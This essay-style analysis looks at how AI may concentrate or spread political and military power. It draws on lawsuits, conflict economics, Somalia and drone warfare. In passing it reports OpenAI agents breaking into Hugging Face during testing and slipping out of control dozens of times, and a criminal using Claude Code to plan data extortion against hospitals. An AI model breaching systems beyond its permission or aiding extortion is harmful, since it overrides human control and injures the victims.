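California has found it harder to get what it wants. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable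 Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports. The court has not yet ruled. If the allegation is true, a company that mostly obeys the law can still withhold the information a government most needs.

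The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises for much of this oversight. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September. In December they agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Until they report, the accord is little evidence of whether outsiders can check these companies.

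The promises are voluntary, but companies know the government can punish them for not cooperating. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the White House's AI task force, threatened in October to use export controls against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Congress could replace such threats with clearer powers. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

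### Public ownership

Some people want the government to own the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls this "a sovereignty question" and would pay the current owners nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. In June President Trump raised a milder option, saying the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By November Washington owned shares in 40 companies across the economy, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes these stakes as "bids for control" rather than rescues.

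R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes public ownership and points out that every major technological revolution has brought similar demands. The government can also become more involved without public ownership. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

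Public ownership would make it harder for a company's chief executive to use AI against the state, which is the danger Cotra describes. It could also make a coup by a president easier. If the government merged the companies into one project, the president might command both the army and the strongest AI. Owning shares in several competing companies would be safer, especially if Congress and the courts could inspect their work. The disputes of 2026 mostly set a government against a company, so they are weak evidence about whether a legislature or a court could stop a president and an AI company working together.

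## The view that many small authorities would replace the state

The state's work could pass to thousands of small bodies, such as gated communities, private cities and online platforms. Nobody would rule the whole country, as a president or company that seized the state would. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, described how this might happen in his 2023 essays *AI and Leviathan*.

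### Hammond's scenario

Hammond assumes that AI improves quickly while the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s, tax revenue falls as income moves from workers to owners and AI accountants complicate everyone's returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overload the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators, whose AI judges can read all the evidence in an afternoon. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks.

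By the 2040s, many cities have become company towns that pay for security out of land rents. They scan every car at checkpoints and test wastewater for engineered germs. The federal government mostly hands out contracts, and its army spends its time on threats inside the country.

Hammond compares private cities to airports. An airport can search passengers and overcharge them for lunch, and people put up with it because they chose to be there. He thinks people would accept similar terms from a private city as long as they could leave.

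### Why cheaper bargaining might shrink a government

Hammond's explanation comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when people could simply sign contracts with one another. Coase answered that contracts have transaction costs, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps the bargain. A company avoids some of these costs by hiring people and telling them what to do. Hammond thinks governments exist for much the same reason.

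Suppose smoke from a factory does $10 of harm to each of 1,000 households, and a filter would cost $4,000. The households would gain $6,000 by buying the filter together. But if reaching an agreement costs $8 per household, the talks would cost $8,000, which is more than the households would gain. A government would do better by ordering the factory to fit a filter. If AI agents could negotiate for 10 cents per household, the talks would cost $100, and the households would have less need of a government.

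Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines AI agents bargaining like this all day. A delivery truck's agent might pay a small fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or take another route if the fee was too high. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, also thinks AI is collapsing transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand.

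Even if negotiating were easy, each household would gain most if the other 999 paid for the filter, and someone would have to make sure the factory kept it running. Krier acknowledges the related problem that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it. For example, a warlord could break even a perfect contract negotiated by an AI agent.

Easier monitoring also helps governments. Hammond's second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US government between 1817 and 1905. As railways and the telegraph spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

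He expects AI to weaken liberal governments anyway, because companies adopt it faster than governments do and constitutions restrain them less. If software could detect lies, the Fifth Amendment would still let a suspect refuse to answer the police, but an employer could secretly run the software on a recording of a meeting. This is a good reason to expect more private surveillance, but it doesn't show that the state would lose its monopoly on force. The employer would still call the police if someone broke in.

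Uber is one of Hammond's examples of a private company taking over regulation. He writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, as riders came to rely on Uber's ratings instead of the city's rules. He has also argued that rival platforms keep such companies in check, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Uber forms of governance*. But New York kept the power to overrule Uber. Its taxi commission still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers.

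### How Hammond's predictions have fared

Hammond's predictions for 2024 to 2027 have a year left to run, and some have been fairly accurate so far. He expected most content on the internet to be AI-generated, and the marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new English-language web articles. He also expected websites to shut out bots. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

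Other predictions look less accurate. He wrote of the "twilight of copyright", but in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books. He expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they did so during a test and were not a worm spreading on its own. Governments have not rushed to nationalise computing and telecommunications either, although some have bought shares in companies.

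These predictions are mostly about the internet, so they are little evidence of whether states will break up. Hammond expects tax revenue to fall and courts to become overwhelmed only in 2032–2035. So far the US government has gained power over AI companies. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models on the day it received a government order.

In Forethought's interview *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* (2026), Hammond still thought falling transaction costs could push people towards private alternatives to government. But he also offered Estonia, which provides most public services through software, as a model for governments that want to keep up. The blog *the black chord* (2026) describes Hammond's preference as a kind of "technofeudalism", in which people choose between services and spend less time on politics. If that is right, he now favours an outcome that he presented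 in 2023 as the result of governments failing to adapt.

### *The Sovereign Individual*

James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, made a similar prediction in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). They argued that technology determines how much anyone can gain from violence. A government can easily tax a factory because the factory cannot move. But they expected digital money to put the wealth of the rich beyond "the clamoring hands of mass democracy", so governments would have to compete for rich residents.

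Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, say the book correctly predicted automated contracts, personalised news and public anger at people who moved their money abroad. But they read it as a plan rather than a forecast, one that encourages a rich minority to treat citizenship as an investment and escape their obligations to everyone else. They emphasise its influence on Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, who has called it the most influential book he has read.

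Gane and Burrows say that they trace shared ideas and cannot show that the book caused anything. The career of Thiel, one of the book's best-known admirers, fits its prediction poorly. In a 2020 preface, he argued that AI favours central control and that cryptocurrency offers a way to escape it. Yet he invested in AI, and Palantir sells it to governments, including through a contract with Britain's National Health Service initially worth £330 million. He has therefore made a great deal of money from the state. This arrangement looks more like Bremmer's "hybrid Leviathan" than a world of many small authorities.

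The prediction about taxes also looks wrong so far. Rich countries still collect about a third of their national income in tax, roughly the same share as in 1997.

### Governments that formed to share water

Small authorities can replace the state peacefully only if people can create order by agreement. Philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke thought they could, because everyone gains from a government that keeps the peace or judges disputes. Olson argued that this works only in small groups. One way around his objection is for each small group to agree internally and then send a leader to negotiate with the others. A hundred leaders could represent a population of 100,000.

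*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) finds evidence that some of the first states began in this way. Southern Iraq gets too little rain for farming, so its early farmers stayed close to the rivers. In about 2850 BCE a river burst its banks and shifted to a new course, typically 30 to 40 kilometres away. Farmers on the old course now needed long canals, which several extended families had to build and maintain together.

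The researchers used this event to test two explanations of where states come from. If states come from rulers who want to take people's crops, a government would form along the rivers, where crops still grew. If they come from people who need someone to organise canals, a government would form where the river had disappeared.

They divided the region into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and followed them through five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They compared squares that had lost their river with squares whose access to water had not changed. A square's chance of belonging to a state averaged 6% across the study, and losing the river raised it by 14 percentage points. Most of the effect came from new states rather than from old ones expanding. Canals became 12 points more likely. The nearest city was 11 points more likely to have a defensive wall and 21 points more likely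 to have left clay tablets, most of which recorded payments of tribute.

The river's departure led people to form states mainly in densely settled areas. The effect was 18 points there and close to zero in sparse areas, where people had less to gain from cooperating and could more easily become nomads. The rulers of these states had little direct power over individuals and worked through the heads of families. These heads appear more often in the 5,885 searchable tablets once states had formed.

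This evidence is weaker than the number of squares suggests. The study rests mainly on one river shift and about five new states, and archaeologists have had to guess at some of the borders. Whoever controls a canal can also cut off a farmer's water, so a ruler who only wanted tribute might have liked canal land too. Allen and colleagues accept that a government formed by agreement can later turn on its subjects. The study is still good evidence that not every government began with a bandit.

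### Somalia without a government

Somalia is an example of a modern state that disappeared. In January 1991, rebels drove out General Siad Barre, who had ruled since a coup in 1969, but they could not agree on a successor. Clan militias fought over the capital, Mogadishu, and the war helped cause a famine. Foreign troops arrived in 1992 and left in 1995 without restoring a government.

Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, argued that Somalis were nevertheless better off than they had been under Barre. He compared 18 measures of development from the last years of Barre's rule with figures from 2000 to 2005, and 14 had clearly improved. The blog post *improving lot of somalia* (2010) reproduces some of them:

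| | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| One-year-olds immunised against measles | 30% | 40% |
| One-year-olds immunised against tuberculosis | 31% | 50% |
| Physicians per 100,000 people | 3.4 | 4 |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

Some of these numbers are hard to trust. Leeson's data show the share of babies with low birth weight falling from 16% to 0.3%, far below the rate in any rich country. He also classed the drop in income as uncertain rather than as a decline. His comparison leaves out the worst years of the war, and foreign aid and new medicines might have improved health under any government. *Somalia after state collapse*, by Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, partly answers this last objection by comparing Somalia with other African countries and finding that its economic performance had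 improved relative to theirs.

The years without a state were still terrible for many people. According to Warsame, violence and the famines it caused killed more than 360,000 people after 1991, and over 3.2 million of Somalia's nine million people needed aid in 2010. Leeson's case is most convincing as an argument that having no government may be better than having a very bad one like Barre's, whose army bombed Somali cities.

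Much of the remaining order came from clan law, known as *xeer*. Elders settle disputes between families, and a killer's relatives jointly compensate the victim's relatives, traditionally with 100 camels for a man's life. Because relatives have to pay, they have a reason to restrain anyone who might start a feud. But the system depends on each side being able to retaliate, so members of weak clans often could not collect what they were owed.

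In the north, clan elders used these customs to build a government. At a 1993 conference in the town of Borama, they spent months negotiating a peace and chose a president for Somaliland. The elders received their own chamber in Somaliland's parliament, and merchants lent the new government money. Somaliland is good evidence that groups can create a state by agreement, although its leaders did not have to bargain with the warlords who were fighting over Mogadishu.

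### Merchants and the Islamic Courts

In the south, traders had to pay a different militia every few miles. In *Jihad & Co.* (2017), the political scientist Aisha Ahmad argues that Mogadishu's merchants turned to the Islamic Courts because the Courts offered cheaper protection over a larger area. A warlord relied on his own clan and could rarely control much land beyond its territory. The Courts appealed to a shared religion, so they could work across clan lines.

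One protector could charge less than several. Suppose trade on a road is 1 − *T*, where *T* is the total toll. A single group that controls the road, like Olson's ruler, does best to charge 0.5 and collects 0.25. If four groups each control a stretch of the road, each does best to charge 0.2, because it ignores the revenue the others lose when its toll reduces trade. Traders then pay 0.8 in total, four-fifths of the trade disappears, and the four groups share only 0.16. Merging the checkpoints would benefit both the traders and whoever ran them.

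With the merchants' support, the Courts defeated the warlords and took Mogadishu in June 2006. They removed checkpoints and reopened the airport and seaport, which had been closed for about a decade. They ruled the capital until December, when Ethiopia, which feared an Islamist government next door, invaded and quickly defeated them.

The Courts' youth militia, al-Shabaab, survived and led the fight against the Ethiopians. It came to rule most of southern Somalia, and it kept collecting taxes after African Union troops pushed it out of the main cities. In 2020 the Hiraal Institute, a Somali research group, estimated that al-Shabaab raised at least $15 million a month, more than half of it in Mogadishu, which the government controlled. In 2024 the US Treasury put its income at over $100 million a year. Both estimates are rough, but either would be a large income for a group without a recognised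 state.

Al-Shabaab gives drivers receipts that they can show at its other checkpoints, so a trader often pays it only once per trip. Its courts attract people from government areas who want a quick ruling. But the group kills people who refuse to pay. By Tilly's test it runs a racket, even if its customers sometimes find it more reliable than the government. The merchants had wanted cheaper protection, and many ended up paying both al-Shabaab and the state.

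### Would small authorities last?

Southern Somalia's small authorities did not last long once a larger group could offer cheaper protection. Hammond thinks small authorities would commonly have this problem. He was an anarchist as a teenager, but he came to believe that a patchwork of small jurisdictions would be vulnerable to conquest and that its members would have to merge to defend themselves. In his scenario, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours, so he seems to regard the patchwork as possibly temporary.

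History mostly supports him. Tilly counted about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The city-states of southern Iraq lasted for roughly five centuries after the river moved, until Sargon of Akkad conquered them. Konrad and Skaperdas's model, in which self-governing groups struggle to survive near predatory lords, also supports him. But people living in a patchwork that could last five centuries might not care much that it would eventually end.

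Small authorities can last longer when a larger power protects them or when their neighbours agree to leave them alone. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868. A gated community in Florida depends on courts to enforce its contracts and on the US army to keep out invaders. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose 26 cantons have a lot of freedom within a working federation, with Afghanistan, where local groups were also strong but had no such federation.

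A private city is also vulnerable to the government it is trying to replace. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has its own business regulations and arbitration centre. Honduras's congress repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the country's supreme court ruled in 2024 that zones like Próspera were unconstitutional. Próspera's developers had created a private legal system, but they needed other states to uphold their rights, so in December 2022 they responded to the repeal by claiming almost $11 billion from Honduras under an international treaty.

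### Who would be left outside?

In Hammond's scenario, not everyone lives in a safe private city. People who cannot afford private guards rarely leave their city except to travel to another secure zone, and militias and drug cartels threaten those who stay in the countryside. A city funded by land rents would want residents who make its land more valuable, so it would have little reason to admit poor or seriously ill people. Its right to exclude people is also part of its appeal to everyone else.

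*The black chord* is more hopeful. The blog argues that if rulers no longer need people's labour, they have no reason to stop them from leaving, so people could escape the worst places as long as one decent place would take them. But other places would also have less reason to admit people whose work nobody needs. Many Somalis who fled the war after 1991 were not free to choose another government. They ended up in Kenya's Dadaab refugee camps, where the government restricted their movement and most could not legally work outside, and some of their grandchildren were born there.

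The United Arab Emirates shows that a place can also admit people without making them members. Almost nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, and very few can become citizens. Hammond, who discussed the UAE as a preview of government in a very rich society, said that it treated guest workers better than some neighbouring countries did. A listener replied to Forethought that the UAE was probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, whose fighters may have killed 60,000 people in the city of El Fasher. The UAE denies arming them. If the listener is right, a small, well-run country can be safe for its residents and still help make other places much more dangerous.

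Poor people would have more power if private cities had to compete for them. A government could help by giving every resident a voucher for security and schooling, which a city could cash only if it admitted anyone who applied. But this would work only if the government could still collect taxes from the rich and punish cities that cheated.

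## Does AI concentrate the means of force or spread them?

Private cities and clan governments can survive only if no neighbour can easily conquer them. If AI gave nearly everyone similar weapons, many small rulers could hold out against one another, and Hammond's private cities depend on this. Cotra's runaway company depends on AI giving one group weapons that nobody else could match, with which it could absorb the rest.

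Whether AI concentrates or spreads the means of force depends partly on how unequal the weapons are, and partly on how much that inequality affects the outcome of a fight. A state with ten times as many drones as its rivals might take all their territory, or it might end up with only slightly more than they have. Economists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with Jack Hirshleifer's models.

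### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defined anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He thought such a system could be fairly orderly. The 2009 book version gives examples such as gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition and miners fighting claim jumpers in the California gold rush.

In the model, two sides each hold part of a resource such as farmland, and each divides its effort between farming and fighting for more land. Their shares depend on how hard they fight:

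A's share / B's share = (A's fighting effort / B's fighting effort)^*m*

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is, meaning how much an advantage in fighting effort increases a side's share of the spoils. Suppose A puts in twice as much effort as B. If *m* is 0.5, the ratio of their shares is the square root of 2, or about 1.4, so A gets 59% of the land. If *m* is 3, the ratio is 8 and A gets 89%. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) applied the same idea to strikes, lawsuits and crime.

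Anarchy lasts in this model only if decisiveness (*m*) is below 1 and each side earns enough to live on. Decisiveness matters because land won in one round provides resources for fighting in the next. Suppose A and B start with equal land, but A always devotes a 10% larger share of its resources to fighting. If *m* is 0.5, A's lead stops growing when it has 52% of the land. If *m* is 0.9, it stops at 70%. If *m* is 1, the ratio of A's land to B's grows by 10% every round without limit. If *m* is 1.5, A has 95% of the land after six rounds.

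The income threshold has no fixed value, because it depends on what people need. Suppose the land would produce 100 units of food if everyone farmed full time, and each side needs 20 to survive. With the model's simplest formulas, two equal sides behave as follows:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share won with twice the effort | Effort each equal side spends on fighting | Food each side produces | Does anarchy last? |
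|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33% | 33 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 63% | 60% | 20 | Barely |
| 0.9 | 65% | 82% | 9 | No, both sides starve |
| 3 | 89% | No stable level | – | No, one side takes over |

The same arithmetic limits how many groups can share a territory. If *m* is 0.5, three equal groups produce 20 units each and just survive, but four produce only 14 each.

When anarchy breaks down, one side may become the ruler, or the result may be what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds land for long and people consume what they find as they move. Amorphy is close to Olson's world of roving bandits. A poor territory could therefore lose its small authorities without a state replacing them.

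*The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) found that anarchy could survive even when decisiveness was well above 1. Its model includes people's preference for letting other members of their group do the fighting. An army of obedient machines would not have this problem, so Hirshleifer's original model may describe it better. Hausken also found that fewer groups can coexist when fighting is more decisive or costs less. Cheap AI weapons might therefore reduce the number of rulers, although people often assume the opposite.

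### How a weaker side can keep up

A poorer group can do surprisingly well when fighting is not very decisive, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. In the version Caruso explains in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, two sides fight over what they have produced, and *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, is 1. There is only one round, so neither side can carry an advantage into a later one.

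Suppose one side has 120 units of resources and the other has 60. Each does best to spend 45 on weapons. Together they produce 90 with what remains and, being equally armed, split it equally. A unit spent on weapons reduces output by one unit, whichever side spends it, so both sides stop at 45, when the lost output from spending more would outweigh the larger share. Incomes stay equal as long as the richer side has less than three times the poorer side's resources. Above that ratio, the poorer side spends everything on weapons. With 20 units against 200, it would still end up with about 30% of the output.

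This may be one reason why armed groups survive against much richer governments. But AI could change how decisive fighting is. Wittenberg (2022), in *Predatory equilibria*, expects more sophisticated weapons to make fighting more decisive, because their owners can demand a larger share of what a society produces. Wittenberg treats access to weapons separately, citing apartheid South Africa, which restricted black people's access to guns.

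AI might spread force in one way while concentrating it in another. A model that anyone can download would give more people access to good planning and technical advice. A system that could disable an enemy's entire army in an hour would make fighting more decisive. If both existed, many groups would have similar weapons, but a group with a slight lead could still defeat all the others.

### Papazyan's model of power

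*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) studies what happens when many groups compete for power over several generations. Power here means anything that improves a group's chance of winning a conflict over resources, including weapons, lobbying and political connections. Groups have to spend resources to build power, and it decays if they stop. Building it quickly takes disproportionately more resources.

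Two groups with similar power push each other to build more, because even a small lead noticeably improves their chances. A group that is far behind usually gives up, since catching up would take too many resources. Over time, the groups settle into one of the only three stable arrangements: all are equally strong (or equally powerless), a few strong ones dominate, or one dictator does.

Equality becomes harder to maintain as the number of groups grows. When *N* groups are equally strong, the benefit of a little more power is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This is 0.25 for two groups, 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. A group facing 99 equals will probably lose no matter what it does, so it has little reason to keep paying for weapons. Suppose the weapons needed to maintain that extra power cost 0.125 on the same scale. Six equal groups would find them worth buying, but seven would not,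 and their equality would not last.

A few strong groups can last in a large society because each faces only a few serious opponents. A dictator can last too, but needs more power to stay safe as the number of subjects grows, because even powerless people have a small chance of winning.

If AI halved the resources every group needs to maintain power, 14 groups could stay equal instead of six. This conflicts with Hausken's result that fewer groups survive when fighting takes fewer resources, so we can't tell from theory alone whether cheap weapons would produce more rulers. If AI helped only the leading group in this way, it would widen that group's lead.

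Papazyan's conclusion that unchecked competition leaves power with a few assumes that groups cannot form alliances or invest in production. It also assumes that the resources they fight over stay the same when more groups join. Papazyan shows that equality can survive in a large society if these resources grow fast enough. Very patient groups would also stay equal, because they would give up a lot now for an advantage that lasted indefinitely. The model is about political power in general, not AI specifically.

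Outsiders can also prevent one group from winning. Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013) argues that conflict between societies tends to produce a single dominant power when outsiders have little influence. But outsiders often have a lot of influence, as Ethiopia did when it drove the Islamic Courts out of Mogadishu.

### Weapons and political rights

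Some writers think the cost of weapons helps determine who gets political rights. George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that expensive weapons, such as tanks and bombers, tend to favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones, such as rifles and hand grenades, give ordinary people a chance.

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* applies a similar argument to AI. Armoured horsemen needed costly equipment and years of training, which autocracies could provide more easily than democracies. Guns made the number of fighters more important, so a knight could no longer count on defeating a peasant revolt. The essay suggests that robots could reverse this change, because a ruler with robot soldiers would need less popular support and could give orders that human soldiers might refuse.

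Ancient Athens partly fits the argument. Its navy depended on skilled rowers, mostly from the middle and lower classes, as one reply to the essay points out. But another reply argues that Athens' voters were well-trained heavy infantry rather than interchangeable peasants. Both replies suggest that soldiers gain rights when a ruler needs them and they are organised enough to demand something in return. Even so, only 10–20% of Athens' residents were citizens.

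Orwell's argument has many counterexamples. Longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of armoured cavalry by about 1500, but most Europeans did not get the vote for another three or four centuries. The Soviet Union armed millions of infantrymen and remained a dictatorship. Cheap rifles in Somalia in the 1990s helped warlords more than voters. After 1945, the strongest weapons were nuclear missiles that only a few governments could afford, yet the number of democracies grew. The cost of weapons probably matters, but much less than the argument suggests.

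Broad participation may also help a country win wars. The economist Galbraith found "remarkably strong" evidence that the more egalitarian of two countries at war tends to win. If egalitarian countries win because their soldiers are more committed, replacing soldiers with robots would reduce that advantage.

### Evidence that AI is spreading force

Drones have made precise attacks much cheaper. The Syrian rebel group HTS could build its own in garages. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at distant air bases. Each drone cost a tiny fraction of what a bomber costs, and some could use AI to continue their mission if they lost their signal. But the operation took a professional intelligence service about 18 months to prepare. AI would spread force further if it could do some of that preparation for a small group.

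Governments benefit from drones too. In late 2021, Ethiopia's government used armed drones bought abroad to help stop Tigrayan rebels advancing towards the capital. Rebels can make small drones but usually find it harder to buy large ones that can stay in the air for a day.

AI has also made cyber extortion easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The AI helped the criminal decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. A few years earlier, such an operation would probably have taken a team of skilled hackers.

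Anthropic could ban the criminal's accounts, but nobody can cut off someone using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Users can also retrain open-weight models to remove the safeguards.

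A gap of a few months still gives defenders some time. If a hospital's software supplier has a better model than criminals have, it can find and fix flaws before the criminals can exploit them. But many hospitals take months to install a fix. The gap would also give whoever is ahead a bigger advantage if AI research sped up as much as Cotra expects.

The Nigerian jihadists who used AI for planning fit this pattern of gradual spread. They used models far weaker than those available in 2026, and they still needed men to carry out the attacks.

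### Evidence that AI is concentrating force

Very few organisations can afford to build the strongest models. Amazon alone expected to spend more than $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for AI. That is more than a thousand times what HTS earned in a good year from its Bab al-Hawa border crossing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

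Leading companies and governments also keep some of the best models to themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, and its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In both cases, OpenAI had capabilities that most outsiders could not use.

An armed group that copies a model still needs computers to run it at scale. If the group has eight chips and a company with the same model has a million, the company can run 125,000 times as many copies. If success followed Hirshleifer's formula, the group would win about 0.3% of the spoils with an *m* of 0.5 and 24% with an *m* of 0.1. Nobody has measured how decisive computing power is in a conflict, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. A few copies may be enough to plan an ambush, but a search for unknown flaws in every bank's software could use as many as the company had.

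Large computing centres are also easy to find and attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. A ruler who depended on a few such sites would have to defend them against anyone with cheap drones. The owner of a million chips might be much weaker after a week without electricity.

Overall, the evidence suggests that AI is enabling more people to cause serious harm, while only a few companies, and the governments that can control them, can still build and run the strongest systems. Those governments currently have the advantage. A government with neither large computing centres nor a close ally that has them is much weaker, and could lose power to both local armed groups and foreign companies.

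### Destroying things and holding territory

Ruling takes more than the ability to destroy things. Vectus Global's drone strikes have not defeated Haiti's gangs, and JNIM has to send men to Poutchi to collect its taxes, because drones alone could burn the village's crops but not collect a share of them.

Extortion also differs from taxation. The criminal who used Claude Code was closer to a roving bandit than to a ruler. He would have made $8.5 million if all 17 of his victims had paid $500,000 each, but he could not protect them from the next criminal, so they would have had little reason to keep paying him.

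Holding territory has traditionally taken a lot of people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents, which would mean 460,000 for a country with Syria's population. HTS held Idlib with only three or four core fighters per 1,000 residents, but it had help from Turkish troops, and many residents preferred it to Assad's government. The number of fighters needed therefore depends heavily on whether residents accept the ruler.

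Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether robots would change this. One argued that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate, and that robots are no better at this than soldiers. If people weren't convinced, insurgents could keep attacking mines and roads until the occupier left. Others replied that an attacker may not want to occupy anything. For example, Russia might settle for a Ukraine that could not raise a serious army, and a ruler who wanted only minerals might need to guard only the mines.

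The disagreement is partly about how much violence the ruler would accept. A ruler willing to kill or expel everyone near a mine could hold it with machines, without anyone's consent, but one who wanted taxes from farms, shops and offices would need people to keep working in them. AI could help by watching roads, checking payments and identifying suspects, but this requires records, electricity and communications that an opponent can damage.

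AI could therefore spread the power to destroy while concentrating the power to govern. Large organisations would be best able to run the surveillance and tax systems, but many small groups could disrupt them. A few rulers might then govern and spend heavily on defence. If the disruption did enough damage, governing might not be profitable for anyone. Hirshleifer's model leaves out this danger because fighting in it never damages the land. In Wittenberg's model, the sides fight over what they produce instead, and the economy can collapse when they are evenly matched and taking from others is very effective.

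### What evidence would settle it

Future wars would provide some of the best evidence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the best way to tell whether attack or defence has the advantage is to look at how wars go. Long wars of attrition suggest that defence is stronger, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack is. The same evidence would help us estimate how decisive fighting is. In Ukraine, both sides used huge numbers of drones and the front still moved slowly for years, which suggests that drones have not made fighting very decisive so far. It would be much more worrying if a country with a six-month lead in AI defeated an otherwise equal opponent within days.

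Several other observations would help:

- **How many people it takes to hold territory.** If a group governed a few million unwilling people with a tenth of HTS's fighters, AI would have made ruling much easier. It would matter whether small groups could do this or only those with large computing centres.
- **How far behind open-weight models are in practice.** Benchmark scores are less useful here than whether groups using open-weight models can break into systems that the leading companies have already tried to secure.
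- **How quickly victims recover.** If hospitals and power companies could restore service within hours, cheap attacks would give small groups little power over them.
- **What happens when a supplier cuts off an armed group.** If the group kept fighting and collecting taxes with its own copy of a model, control over the best models would matter less than it now seems to.

Some of this evidence may come too late to be useful. A company or government with a decisive lead would have good reasons to hide it, and outsiders might not learn how decisive the lead was until someone used it.

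## What could a new ruler tax?

A group that wins a territory needs a steady income to pay for soldiers and weapons. HTS got one from a border crossing, and the East India Company got one from taxing Bengal. Where a ruler settles and how many officials he needs depend partly on what people own and how easily they can hide it. The best evidence comes from eastern Congo, where armed groups tried to tax two minerals, one hard to hide and the other easy.

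### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The Congolese government has had little control over much of the country's east since the 1990s. Local militias, groups with foreign ties and army units acting for their own profit have fought over its mines and villages. No official records describe how these groups ruled, so *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) uses histories collected from residents. These cover 239 villages and the 411 mines linked to them for every year from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village, where they interviewed six to eight households in private, trained local people to compile a separate history, and compared the accounts at a day-long meeting.

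Coltan is an ore used in electronics. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of it a day, and porters carry it out on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams a day and can hide it in his clothes or swallow it. A roadblock outside the mine will therefore catch nearly all the coltan but very little of the gold.

Both minerals became much more valuable for reasons that had little to do with Congo. In early 2000 Sony announced that it would release the PlayStation 2 for Christmas, and processing firms rushed to buy coltan for the console. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose more slowly, mostly after 2006, as investors looked for safe investments. By 2012 it cost up to six times as much as before.

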